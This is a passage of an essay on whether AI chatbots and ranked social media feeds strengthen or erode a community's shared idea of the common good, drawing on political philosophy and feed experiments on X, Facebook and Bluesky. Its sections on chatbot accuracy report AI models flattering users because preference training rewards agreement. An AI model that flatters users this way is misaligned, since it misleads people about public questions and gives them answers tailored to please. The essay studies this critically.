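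Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative", Hvylya reports, and says his own extensive use of LLMs is the main reason he believes it. He expects an effect only "at the margin", because most people pay little attention to politics and because communication technologies matter less than deeper political and economic forces.

### Do chatbots make people's pictures of reality converge?

Williams builds on *Pro-social media*, an essay by the journalist Dylan Matthews that classifies media by their effect on a population's sense of reality. Matthews counts the printing press and social media as "diverging" technologies and American network television as a "converging" one. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. The networks wanted the same broad audience and relied on the same official sources, so they told viewers much the same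 thing.

Matthews thinks LLMs belong in the same category as television. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she hadn't, which many conservatives in the thread didn't want to hear. Matthews reports that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers, and he attributes this to their training on very similar text. A feed is also based on data recorded about each user, whereas a chatbot behaves roughly the same way for everyone until a user gives it some context.

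The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds reasons based on how models are made. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, they recruit from the same few thousand researchers, and they train their models to follow mainstream expert opinion. In 2025 xAI tried to push Grok away from the mainstream. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI had to reverse many of the changes.

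One objection is that people can use the same model for opposite purposes, since a chatbot will write the best available argument for almost any position. The Argument replies that production can be centralised even when the output diverges, as it was with printing. That is a fair point about who holds power, but it doesn't defend the claim about shared reality, because two neighbours who each ask for the best case for their own side will read different things even if one company produced both. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* goes further and predicts that people surrounded by personalised AI content will have no shared understanding left on which to base collective decisions.

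Matthews expects heavy personalisation to remain rare because it takes effort, but chatbots that remember earlier conversations gather context without any effort from the user. He admits flattery worries him most, because when a model supports one user's delusions, its answers no longer converge with those other users get. He suspects this happens to a minority of users, after long conversations, but says he doesn't know.

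### Selling accuracy and selling attention

Both men's arguments depend on chatbots staying accurate, and Williams argues that AI companies have a commercial reason to keep them accurate. A social media platform sells its users' attention to advertisers, so it benefits from whatever keeps people scrolling. An AI company hopes to make huge profits by putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", and partisan or false answers would make that product worse and expose the company to lawsuits and embarrassment. Schneier and Sanders, in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, likewise argue that companies selling subscriptions will have to earn their customers' trust, though they leave open whether subscriptions can sustain the business.

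In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. By February hundreds of millions of people on the free version could see them, and within six weeks they were generating revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 million. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, the psychologists William Brady and Eli Finkel say they think this undermines the comparison with social media. They worry that a company paid for attention will make many small design choices that lengthen conversations, which agreeing with people does. Such choices could polarise users without the company intending it, as happened with Facebook. Brady and Finkel don't accuse advertisers of rewriting answers, which OpenAI says advertisers can't do.

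Chatbots flattered users before they carried advertisements, though. In The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, Clay Shirky of New York University traces the flattery to a late stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers and the company adjusts the model towards the ones they like. People like to hear that they are right, so this training rewards flattery as well as accuracy. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less than its predecessor, so many complained that within 72 hours the company promised to bring the old model back. Some of those users were presumably paying customers, so subscriptions don't remove the incentive to flatter.

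The commercial argument is strongest where a wrong answer harms the user. A programmer whose code fails, or a shopkeeper whose tax return is rejected, has a reason to switch to another product. A resident who gets a flattering but false account of the council's finances may never find out, and her mistaken vote has almost no effect on her. Companies therefore have the least commercial reason to be accurate about public questions. Accuracy may still carry over, because the same model answers all these people and a company can't easily make it accurate about tax but not about politics. It is harder to see why the market would produce candour about a user's political grievances, since nothing fails when a chatbot flatters the user about them. Later sections report how often chatbots flatter and how they affect people's beliefs.

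### Lippmann's bureaus and Dewey's public

Williams sees LLMs as a version of the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed in *Public Opinion* (1922). Lippmann argued that the modern world was too large for anyone to know at first hand, so citizens voted based on simplified pictures in their heads. He wanted permanent bureaus whose experts would establish the facts of public affairs independently of the officials who made the decisions, so that nobody could bend the facts to suit a policy. Williams thinks Western countries partly built this after 1945, through larger civil services, science agencies and professional journalism. He calls the result "a golden age of technocracy", while acknowledging its pathologies. According to Hvylya, he also says that Lippmann trusted experts naively and that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong".

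The comparison hides a difference in audience. Lippmann meant his bureaus mainly for administrators and wanted to spare ordinary citizens the burden of expert opinion on every question, whereas chatbots deliver expert opinion to citizens. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) comes closer to Lippmann's design by asking whether LLMs could outperform human experts as advisers to democratic assemblies.

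The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but thought the remedy rested on a mistake about what the public was ignorant of. For Dewey, a public consists of everyone whom other people's dealings affect seriously enough that they need to look after the consequences together. These people often don't know that they form a public until they trace those consequences and tell each other what they have found. Experts can't do this for them, because part of what they need to discover is what they themselves want and suffer. Dewey compared them to people wearing shoes, who know best where the shoes pinch even though a shoemaker knows best how to fix them. He also thought that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with private interests.

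Chatbots provide part of what Dewey wanted by putting the shoemaker's expert knowledge within reach of nearly everyone, which would help any public that wanted to inquire. But they draw mostly on what people have written down. The resident can learn from a chatbot that library visits have fallen by a third, but not that three pensioners spend January in the reading room because they can't afford to heat their flats, unless one of them has said so somewhere. She is more likely to learn this at a meeting, where the others in the room would learn it too. *AI and democratic publics* raises a similar concern, arguing that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on deliberation and randomly chosen assemblies, and should ask how AI changes lasting publics and the feedback they depend on.

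### Agreeing on the facts and agreeing on ends

Users also asked Grok whether the agent in Minneapolis had been justified in using lethal force. Grok said he hadn't, and Matthews treats this as more evidence that models converge on a view of reality. But whether the shooting was justified depends on more than the factual question of which way the car was turning. It also depends on when officers of the state may kill, which no video can settle.

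People can agree on the facts and still disagree about what is fair, as they did over how to allocate donated kidneys. In the late 2000s, the committee that drafts the American rules for kidneys from dead donors considered ranking patients by the extra years of life a transplant would give them. Many people objected to this plan, which would have favoured younger patients. Suppose everyone agrees that a woman of 30 would gain fifteen years from the next kidney, and that a man of 65 would gain five but has waited three years longer. Some will say that the kidney should go where it does the most good. Others will say that his life matters as much to him as hers does to her, and that it is his turn. More data won't settle this, because neither side is mistaken about the data. The rules that took effect in 2014 were a compromise. They offer the best fifth of kidneys first to the patients likely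 to live longest with them, and give waiting time heavy weight in allocating the rest.

These people disagree about ends, or at least about how to weigh them, but like the two residents who differ over the library, they may still share a conception of the common good. That conception didn't come from the figures, since someone indifferent to strangers on a waiting list could accept every figure too. But agreement on the facts stops people from arguing about the wrong thing. If half the country believed that transplants never help anyone over 60, people would hardly begin to debate fairness.

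If Williams and Matthews are right, AI could supply something that public argument needs, but that falls short of a shared conception of the common good. Williams comes close to saying this himself. He thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would very likely reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in the information people get. The conflict over immigration is about what a country should do, and better-informed voters could still lose it and resent the result.

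A chatbot goes wrong when it treats a question about ends as if experts had settled it. Burn-Murdoch claims that chatbots favour expert consensus and moderate views, but the blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) points out that the two can conflict. On climate change, news organisations weakened the expert consensus by giving sceptics and lobbyists airtime for the sake of balance. In the kidney case, experts know about survival but have no comparable authority on fairness, so a chatbot that leans moderate can only offer a compromise, and one that takes a side is not relying on expertise for its answer. Lazar and Manuali (2024) make a sensible distinction in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* They think LLMs can strengthen the informal public sphere, where people become informed and argue, but should not be used in the formal procedures by which a democracy reconciles competing values.

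### Mill's dead dogma

Even if chatbots led nearly everyone to true beliefs, as optimists expect, John Stuart Mill would have objected. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that even a true opinion, if people don't discuss it fully and often, becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth". He thought that people who have never heard an opinion challenged don't know the grounds for it, so they can't defend it against a clever opponent. Eventually they also lose its meaning and repeat the words without acting on them. Mill thought most Christians of his day repeated sayings about the blessedness of the poor in this way.

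For some kinds of knowledge, it may not matter much whether people understand what they rely on. In *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026), Angjelin Hila describes truths that people can use without understanding them. The clearest example is AI-written proofs that a computer has checked in the language Lean. An engineer can safely rely on such a theorem whether or not she can follow it. But people use a conception of the common good as a standpoint for reasoning with one another. If residents all agree that "the library serves everyone" but can't say how, they have nothing to reason with when somebody proposes closing it.

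The golden age of television lends the objection some support. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) says the three networks fostered broad agreement on basic facts but also helped the government wage the Vietnam War "in the name of lies". Matthews recalls that in 1961 CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses. Williams concedes that LLMs might reduce the diversity of views, and that democratic disagreement still has benefits even though experts are now easier to consult.

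He can fairly reply that this danger is some way off. He claims only a marginal effect, and more than half of people get news from social media, so few beliefs lack challengers. Mill expected the number of settled questions to grow as humanity improved, and he welcomed this. But he wanted teachers to find a substitute for the lost opposition, such as Socratic questioning, and a chatbot could plausibly provide that. Unlike the evening news, it can also explain the grounds for a belief in as much detail as anyone wants.

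But Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them "in earnest". A chatbot will argue for closing the library, probably better than most of the resident's neighbours could, but only if she asks it to, and she can stop whenever she likes. A neighbour who would rather spend the money on the youth club may tell her so unasked, and she has to deal with his reasons because he has a vote.

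## The case that the threat is misconceived

Critics of automated judgement fear that people are losing their common ground, and optimists hope that chatbots can restore it, but both camps face two objections. Pluralists say that free societies never had one conception of the good. For example, a resident who wants to keep the library and a neighbour who prefers the youth club may never agree on what makes a good town. Others say that markets, bureaucracies and mass media mechanised judgement long before chatbots existed, so AI only continues an old process.

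### Agreement for different reasons

Some pluralists would drop the idea of the common good altogether. In the 1940s the economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as a system in which people accept or reject their leaders at competitive elections. *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (Mouffe 2000) describes how his successors came to see politics as bargaining between interests. They expected compromise to keep a country stable, and distrusted attempts to rally people behind "an illusory consensus on the common good". If they were right, AI can't do much harm by weakening shared ideas of the common good as long as elections and bargaining still work.

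John Rawls thought bargaining was too weak a basis for a democracy, but in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) he argued that people under free institutions will always hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. He argued that only an oppressive state could keep them agreed on one. He also thought that a doctrine nearly everyone shares tends to become stifling. By that reasoning, a town may well be freer once its residents no longer agree about the purpose of life.

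People with different moral views can share a set of political principles that each of them accepts for different moral reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. For example, one resident might support freedom of worship because her religion teaches that faith must be free. Her neighbour might support it because, like Mill, he thinks people should work out for themselves how to live. A third might have no general theory of life but support it because he thinks fair terms between equal citizens normally outweigh whatever competes with them.

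Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it benefits. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that rulers had a duty to suppress heresy, so each would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough. Roughly this happened in France, where Henry IV granted Protestants toleration in 1598, after decades of civil war, and Louis XIV withdrew it in 1685, when they could no longer resist. In an overlapping consensus, each group would go on supporting the shared principles even if it came to dominate.

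The pluralist objection therefore works against anyone who thinks a community needs a single religion or philosophy. It is weaker against the idea of a shared standpoint for public argument, because Rawls wanted one too. He argued that citizens of a liberal society share the aim of securing justice for one another, which members of a private society lack. But Rawls's standpoint covers only the constitution and the main institutions, so two people who both adopt it can still disagree completely about the library.

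On this account, a community can still lose its fair terms if the consensus decays into a truce. People would go on obeying the same rules, so a survey might detect nothing until one side felt strong enough to break them. A community can also lose its agreement about evidence. Rawls called agreement on principles "worthless" unless citizens also agree on how to assess evidence, and he thought they should rely on common sense and on science where it isn't controversial. If half a country rejects every vote count it dislikes, a shared belief in fair elections won't help much. Williams's hopes for chatbots matter most for this agreement about evidence, which is also where a chatbot that flatters its users could do the most harm.

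### Consensus and exclusion

Mouffe thinks that Rawls's consensus conceals a use of power. Every consensus, she argues, is the temporary result of some group's dominance, and it always excludes somebody. Suppose the council announces that, after a fair discussion, all reasonable residents want to keep the library. The people who wanted the youth club have lost the vote, and the announcement also implies that they are unreasonable. Mouffe would want the council to admit that it made a choice and take responsibility for it. She says nobody should escape that responsibility by invoking general rules or principles. A council that justified its choice by pointing to a model's score would be avoiding responsibility in much the same way.

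Mouffe thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She calls this struggle agonism. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require, which Mouffe calls a "conflictual consensus". Social democrats and neoliberals, for example, each offer their own interpretation of the common good. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she adds that citizens must be able to choose between real alternatives.

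On Mouffe's view, a community could lose legitimate conflict, and AI might damage it in opposite ways. A feed that favours furious posts may lead people to see adversaries as enemies. A chatbot that steers everyone towards the moderate answer may hide real disagreement, though an optimist would probably consider that a success. Mouffe warns that without a contest between political positions, people lose interest in politics or gather around identities that the democratic process can't manage.

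The date of her account also supports the sceptics. In 2000, before Facebook existed, she was already describing widespread cynicism about politicians and important gains for extreme right-wing parties in many European countries. Social media and chatbots may have affected these trends since, but they didn't start them.

Mouffe's argument is less convincing when she says that disputes over the meaning of liberty and equality have no rational resolution, and that changing sides is more like conversion than persuasion. Some people change sides because of an argument. She also grants that a democracy must limit which conflicts count as legitimate, though she wants it to admit that these limits are political. But someone has to defend the limits to the people they exclude. It is hard to see how to do that without offering reasons meant for everyone, which is close to what Rawls asked for.

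### A concept that stays in dispute

A libertarian and a Catholic conservative have different conceptions of the common good. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that people also dispute what the term means, because so much in politics depends on it. Thakkar (2022), in *Working for the Common Good*, quotes her view that the unsettled nature of the concept is "part of the unsettled, contested nature of politics".

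Jaede reports a classification that sets procedural theories beside two other kinds. Aggregative theories identify the common good with conditions that benefit every member of society, or with the greatest total happiness, and unitary theories identify it with a higher purpose such as God or the nation. Contract enforcement shows why the choice of theory matters. Everybody gains from it, but as Thakkar points out, the rich gain more than the poor. If the common good is what benefits everyone, we still have to decide whether the extra gain to the rich is part of it. A proceduralist would ask the citizens to decide, and someone devoted to the greatness of the nation may not care who gains.

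If Mansbridge is right, AI cannot destroy an agreed definition of the common good, because there never was one. But a community could still lose the practice of arguing about what the common good is. Calhoun (1998) argues in *The Public Good as a Social and Cultural Project* that people form their identities and interests partly through public argument, and that nobody can discover the public good independently of that process. A chatbot that gave a billion people the same definition could end the argument. It might also end without any agreement, if each person got a satisfying answer in private and never discussed it with anyone else.

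### Older machinery for judgement

*AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, classes large language models with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as "social technologies", meaning systematic ways of reorganising relations between people. In a market, for example, a baker buys less flour when its price rises, without having to find out that a distant harvest has failed or decide how to respond to it.

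Modern societies are too complex for anyone to grasp in full, so each of these technologies discards most of the detail. A price reduces everything about a harvest to one number, a census reduces a family to a few categories, and an LLM compresses an enormous body of text into a statistical model. A resident who asks an LLM about libraries is dealing indirectly with the people who wrote about them, though to her it feels like a conversation with a machine.

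The details a system discards can make some people richer and others poorer. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where dealers made trade easier by sorting grain into a few broad grades, so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. But the owners of the grain elevators could mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to sell it all at the higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking scheme was doing it. Illinois put grain inspection under state control in 1871, and in 1877 the US Supreme Court upheld the state's power to cap what elevators charged.

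Seen this way, Robodebt and the sentencing rules that drove Lois Forer to resign belong to a long history, and neither involved AI. Anyone who compares today's feeds and chatbots with a community of neighbours judging everything for themselves is comparing them with a way of life that industrial societies gave up long ago.

Farrell and Shalizi don't present this history as reassuring. Markets and bureaucracies replaced more intimate ways of living together, and people who lost out have often found them monstrous. In Maoist China, the central authorities took crops based on provincial statistics that exaggerated the harvests, and more than 30 million people starved. The continuity objection therefore counters the claim that AI is ending an age of unaided human judgement, but it gives no reason to think that the next round of mechanisation will be harmless.

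The comparison also shows that AI systems are likely to miss unusual cases. Training them to perform well on average makes them somewhat worse at handling such cases. If the council uses an LLM to sort a thousand letters about the library, it will probably report the main themes well but may overlook the one letter about pensioners who can't afford heating. A tired clerk might overlook it too, but a clerk who notices an odd case can use it to rethink the policy. Farrell and Shalizi fear that software will instead fit the case into an existing category, perhaps with great confidence.

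Some also argue that AI can't take the politics out of administration. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, a US relief agency, had to choose between stimulating the economy and getting immediate help to the unemployed, and no calculation could show the right balance. This is a good reason to expect that people will always have something to argue about, but they may not argue about it if a busy council can ask a model for a balance and accept its answer.

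### How fast institutions change

AI's continuity with earlier technologies also suggests that its effects will arrive slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which they count as "normal" even though both changed society a great deal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how quickly it affects society.

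In their example from medicine, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years. People who expect AI to remove every obstacle ignore this delay, and people who want to protect existing institutions tend only to point it out. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make the trials faster. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. In the library's town, that might mean keeping the council's public meetings while changing how it collects and responds to residents' views.

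The limit they describe applies better to organisations than to individuals. A council needs budgets, contracts and legal advice before it can automate a decision, while a resident can start using a chatbot on a phone. Hundreds of millions of people did so within a few years, without needing approval from any parliament or council. Because people can change how they learn about public affairs much faster than their institutions can respond, AI may affect public argument quickly even if institutions are slow to change.

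Kapoor and colleagues regard alignment as only one of many defences against AI's risks. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) argues that testing a model before its release doesn't predict risk well, because the harm also depends on how people use the model and on the society around it. The framework therefore assesses a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI.

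The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) reports that the vast majority of expert respondents wanted institutions to lead a coordinated effort to build resilience. Their agreement doesn't show that anyone knows how to build it. Resilience for a shared idea of the common good would presumably include a local newspaper, meetings that people attend, and officials who can overrule the software. Most of these would be worth having even without AI, which makes the proposal easy to support but hard to test.

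### What is new about AI

Critics reply to the continuity objection by pointing to the speed of AI systems, their scope, the small number of companies that control them, and the way they answer each person privately. Most of these are differences of degree.

One difference is how quickly companies can change AI systems. They can update the models behind feeds quickly because these are cheap to train. Frontier LLMs cost far more to train and change less often, though a company can alter a chatbot's hidden instructions at any time. Even if this is only a difference of degree, it matters because courts and regulators work slowly. Australian institutions took about four years to stop Robodebt, and a company could revise a chatbot's instructions hundreds of times in that period.

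The concentration of AI in a few companies has clear precedents, including the three American television networks of the 1960s. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues warned in *How AI Fails Us* that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate decision-making in an engineering elite, but farmers could have made a similar complaint about the owners of Chicago's grain elevators. Farrell and Shalizi also note that power will be less centralised if small, cheap models come to do much of the work of large ones.

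Scope is mostly a matter of degree too. Newspapers covered every subject, and bureaucracies have long recorded people's lives from birth to death. But one product can now explain the library's budget, draft a letter to the council about it and summarise the letters for the councillors. A mistake or slant in the model could therefore enter the discussion at several points, whereas even when a newspaper was biased, people outside its staff wrote letters to the council.

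Answering people privately is the closest AI comes to differing in kind from earlier influences. Everyone who buys a newspaper can read the same editorial, and Illinois farmers faced the same grades, so each group could complain together. A priest or a doctor advises people in private, but only a few of them, and can be questioned later. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each of hundreds of millions of people, and usually nobody else sees it. Feeds and targeted advertisements came close, but somebody wrote each post or advertisement, and other people could find it and object.

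All three pluralist accounts give a reason to care about this difference. Rawls wanted citizens to justify their institutions to one another with reasons they could all recognise. Mouffe's account requires adversaries to meet, and the account of disputed concepts requires people to dispute them. A resident can still take her chatbot's answer to a meeting, and the harm may be small if chatbots tell everyone much the same thing. But Farrell and Shalizi warn that LLMs may give people radically different answers because of their word choices or unstated assumptions. If two neighbours get different accounts of the library's finances, neither will know unless they compare them.

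## What experiments on social media feeds show about public opinion

Social media feeds were personalizing what people saw long before chatbots did, so researchers have had more time to study their effects. Critics usually argue that engagement-based ranking fills people's screens with angry posts, and that reading such posts every day leads people to see the other side as enemies. Researchers have tested both claims, and the evidence about how ranking affects which posts people see is much stronger than the evidence about how it affects their views of the other side.

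### How ranking software orders posts

Engagement-based ranking software predicts actions such as clicks and replies from what a user and people like her did before. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company chose, adds up the results for each post, and puts the post with the highest total at the top.

Suppose a social media company is ranking three posts about the library for a resident's feed, and it counts one reply as much as ten clicks. The numbers below are made up, and real systems use many more predictions.

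| Post | Time | Predicted clicks per 100 views | Predicted replies per 100 views | Score (clicks + 10 × replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council despises the elderly" | 9 am | 8 | 6 | 68 |
| Photo of the library's cat | 11 am | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| The council's budget figures | Noon | 10 | 1 | 20 |

The feed puts the accusation first and the budget post last. A chronological feed, which puts the newest post first, would reverse that order. If the company gave replies no weight, the cat post would come first and the accusation last. The accusation can rank first even if nobody at the company likes angry posts, because the company counts each reply as ten clicks, whether the reply agrees with the post or calls it a lie.

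*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Several hundred American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one. The share of posts from political activists was 27% in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological one, while the share of entertainment was 52% and 42%. The algorithmic feed increased the share of conservative posts more than that of liberal posts, although liberal posts were more common in both feeds.

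The largest political change was in how much news users saw. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one, even though users had chosen to follow these organisations. For a community that needs some agreed facts to argue from, this drop in news may matter more than the modest tilt towards conservative posts.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

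The best-known experiments on feeds took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen, consenting users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or how polarised they were.

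Two companion experiments on Facebook also ran for three months. In one, the researchers removed reshared posts, which cut the amount of political news in the feed. In the other, they reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. Neither change detectably affected people's opinions.

The experiments don't quite show that ranking has little influence on politics, although many readers drew that conclusion. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had temporarily altered its ranking around the election to curb misinformation, so the ranked feed in the comparison was probably milder than usual. A more basic problem is that the participants had already used ranked feeds, often for years. Taking the algorithm away from them can show whether its effects wear off within three months, but not whether it had any effects to begin with.

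### Switching X's algorithm on and off

To find that out, researchers needed people who weren't yet using the algorithm. X had some in 2023 because it let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. This allowed Gauthier and colleagues to test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, and 4,965 completed the experiment. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to use it for about seven weeks that summer.

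Some people therefore had to switch feeds, and the researchers compared them with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table uses the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much people typically differ.

| Outcome | Change after switching the algorithm on | Change after switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 percentage points | +0.9 points (not significant) |
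| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point (not significant) |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |
| Index of all attitudes to policies and current events (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No effect | No effect |

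An effect of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to roughly the 55th. That is a small shift, but it came from changing one setting on one app for seven weeks. The estimate is uncertain, since the data are compatible with effects from 0.04 to 0.21 SD.

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. This gap didn't grow, as it should have if engagement-based ranking turned adversaries into enemies within weeks. The result counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, though some feeds could still have this effect. Gauthier and colleagues note that another team shifted affective polarisation on X by moving hostile posts up or down the feed.

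People changed their views on which public problems mattered most, and those priorities affect what a community argues about. The change seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample is too small to be sure, but if this difference is real, the algorithm moved the parties further apart on the issues without making their members dislike each other more. A survey measuring only warmth towards the other side would not have detected this.

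### Accounts that people go on following

Switching the algorithm on had an effect, but switching it off had none. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference to the accounts people follow. Among users who started on the chronological feed, nearly 12% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end of the experiment, compared with about 8% of those who stayed. The increase was especially clear for accounts of conservative activists. Users who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no significant change in whom they followed.

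If the algorithm shows a resident an activist's posts about wasteful councils and she starts to follow him, she will still see his posts if she later returns to the chronological feed.

The researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed with those of people who had never switched to it. The first group's feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts, so returning to the chronological setting would not have restored the feed they had before.

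This could explain the null results at Meta, where the researchers only switched the algorithm off. Participants presumably kept the accounts, pages and groups that the ranked feed had helped them find. The same explanation fits experiments in which people left Facebook and so lost the posts of everyone they followed. Leaving reduced political polarisation in 2018 and seemed to reduce votes for Trump somewhat in 2020, though the 2020 result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

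A cautious reader might not treat the explanation as settled, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again.

The direct test would be to do that and see whether opinions stayed the same. People who chose a chronological feed were also slightly older than other users, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The results held after adjusting for these differences, but these users may also differ in personality, and perhaps react more strongly to an algorithm they had chosen to avoid.

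The raw figures are another sign that the effect appears early and then persists. The measure of Republican priorities was 38% among people who stayed on the chronological feed. Among those who switched to the algorithm, it was 42 or 43% after seven weeks, close to the 43 or 44% among people who had used the algorithm all along. This comparison is only suggestive, because the long-standing users had not originally been assigned to the algorithm at random.

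The experiment also doesn't show that X's owner wanted this result. Elon Musk had bought the platform the year before the experiment but didn't endorse Trump until 2024, and earlier research had found a tilt towards right-wing content under the previous owners. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in this case was more conservative content. In another country the same method could push opinion the other way. Whether or not anyone intended it, users' priorities moved in a direction they hadn't asked for and probably didn't notice.

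### Wrong beliefs about what other people think

The experiments so far concern people's own views. But sharing a conception of the common good also depends on what people believe about each other. A person's belief about what others in their group think or approve of is called a perceived norm, and it can be wrong.

Suppose most residents privately think that the town owes its children a library, but each believes that the neighbours care only about their own taxes. At a town meeting, a resident who wants to be persuasive will leave out the children and argue that a library raises house prices. Her neighbours do the same, so everyone hears only selfish arguments and becomes more convinced that nobody else cares about the children. The residents still agree about which interests count, but they can't appeal to that agreement in public because none of them knows it exists.

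Bursztyn and colleagues found that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. Men whom the researchers told the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Correcting their beliefs about each other was enough to change what some of them did, without any need to change their values.

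False beliefs about hostility do a different kind of damage. Someone who overestimates how much the other side hates her has reason to doubt that it would keep to fair terms if it became dominant. That gives her reason to treat Rawls's overlapping consensus as only a truce. She may then act in ways that make the other side doubt her too.

### Perceived norms on Bluesky

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether feeds distort such beliefs. The researchers used Bluesky, a platform similar to X that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They recruited 2,000 active American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, of whom 1,475 completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election: a chronological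 feed, an engagement-based feed, or an alternative they had designed.

The engagement-based feed favoured posts that were popular across the platform or resembled what the user had engaged with before. Its users saw 57% more political posts after the election than users of the chronological feed did, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). They also saw more moral outrage and more toxic posts, meaning ones rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Posts from strangers were consistently more toxic than posts from the user's own network.

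Every week Brady and colleagues asked participants to estimate how appropriate other people on Bluesky thought it was to post toxic political content. They also asked for participants' own views, so they could compare what people believed about others with what others actually thought. A referee for *Nature* had pressed for the second question in the published reviews of their plan. Without it, a feed that made people's guesses more accurate could have appeared to mislead them.

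Users of the engagement-based feed came to believe that their own political side disliked the other side more, particularly after the election. The researchers had predicted this result, which bears more directly than the others on whether people trust each other to keep to fair terms.

The result on toxic posts surprised the researchers. Users of the engagement-based feed saw more of these posts but thought that others tolerated them less. Their estimates of tolerance were about five points lower on a 100-point scale than those of people on the chronological feed, who were roughly right on average. (Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* quotes Brady as saying the opposite, but the study's detailed results are clear.) Brady's explanation, in Kellogg Insight, is that toxic posts attract angry replies, and people who see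 the fighting infer that the group disapproves.

So ranking led people to see their own side as more hostile to its opponents, but also less tolerant of abuse, than they otherwise would have. The belief about abuse may do some good if it makes people more polite, but it could also keep them quiet if they fear that many people will attack them for any sharp remark.

Users of every feed overestimated how common toxic posts were, and these effects are small compared with that error. About 6% of posts on Bluesky were toxic, but even users of the chronological feed overestimated the share by more than 30 percentage points. Before the election, users of the engagement-based feed guessed nearly four points lower, which was slightly closer to the truth. Engagement-based ranking was not the main cause of the error, and a chronological feed didn't correct it. One possible explanation is that people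 remember abuse better than harmless posts.

The experiment found no effect on how extreme people's views were on six issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. Differences between the engagement-based and chronological feeds were mostly within one point on a 100-point scale. The experiment also found no large change in what people liked, shared or posted, but this evidence is weaker. So few participants engaged with divisive posts that the data could rule out only very large changes, such as a doubling or more, for most kinds of content.

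### A feed that turns down the loudest users

The researchers' alternative, the "diversified extremity" feed, began with the posts the engagement-based feed would favour and reordered the political ones. It moved down posts that a classifier rated as toxic and posts by people who had posted more than five times in a day, and it moved up posts rated as constructive.

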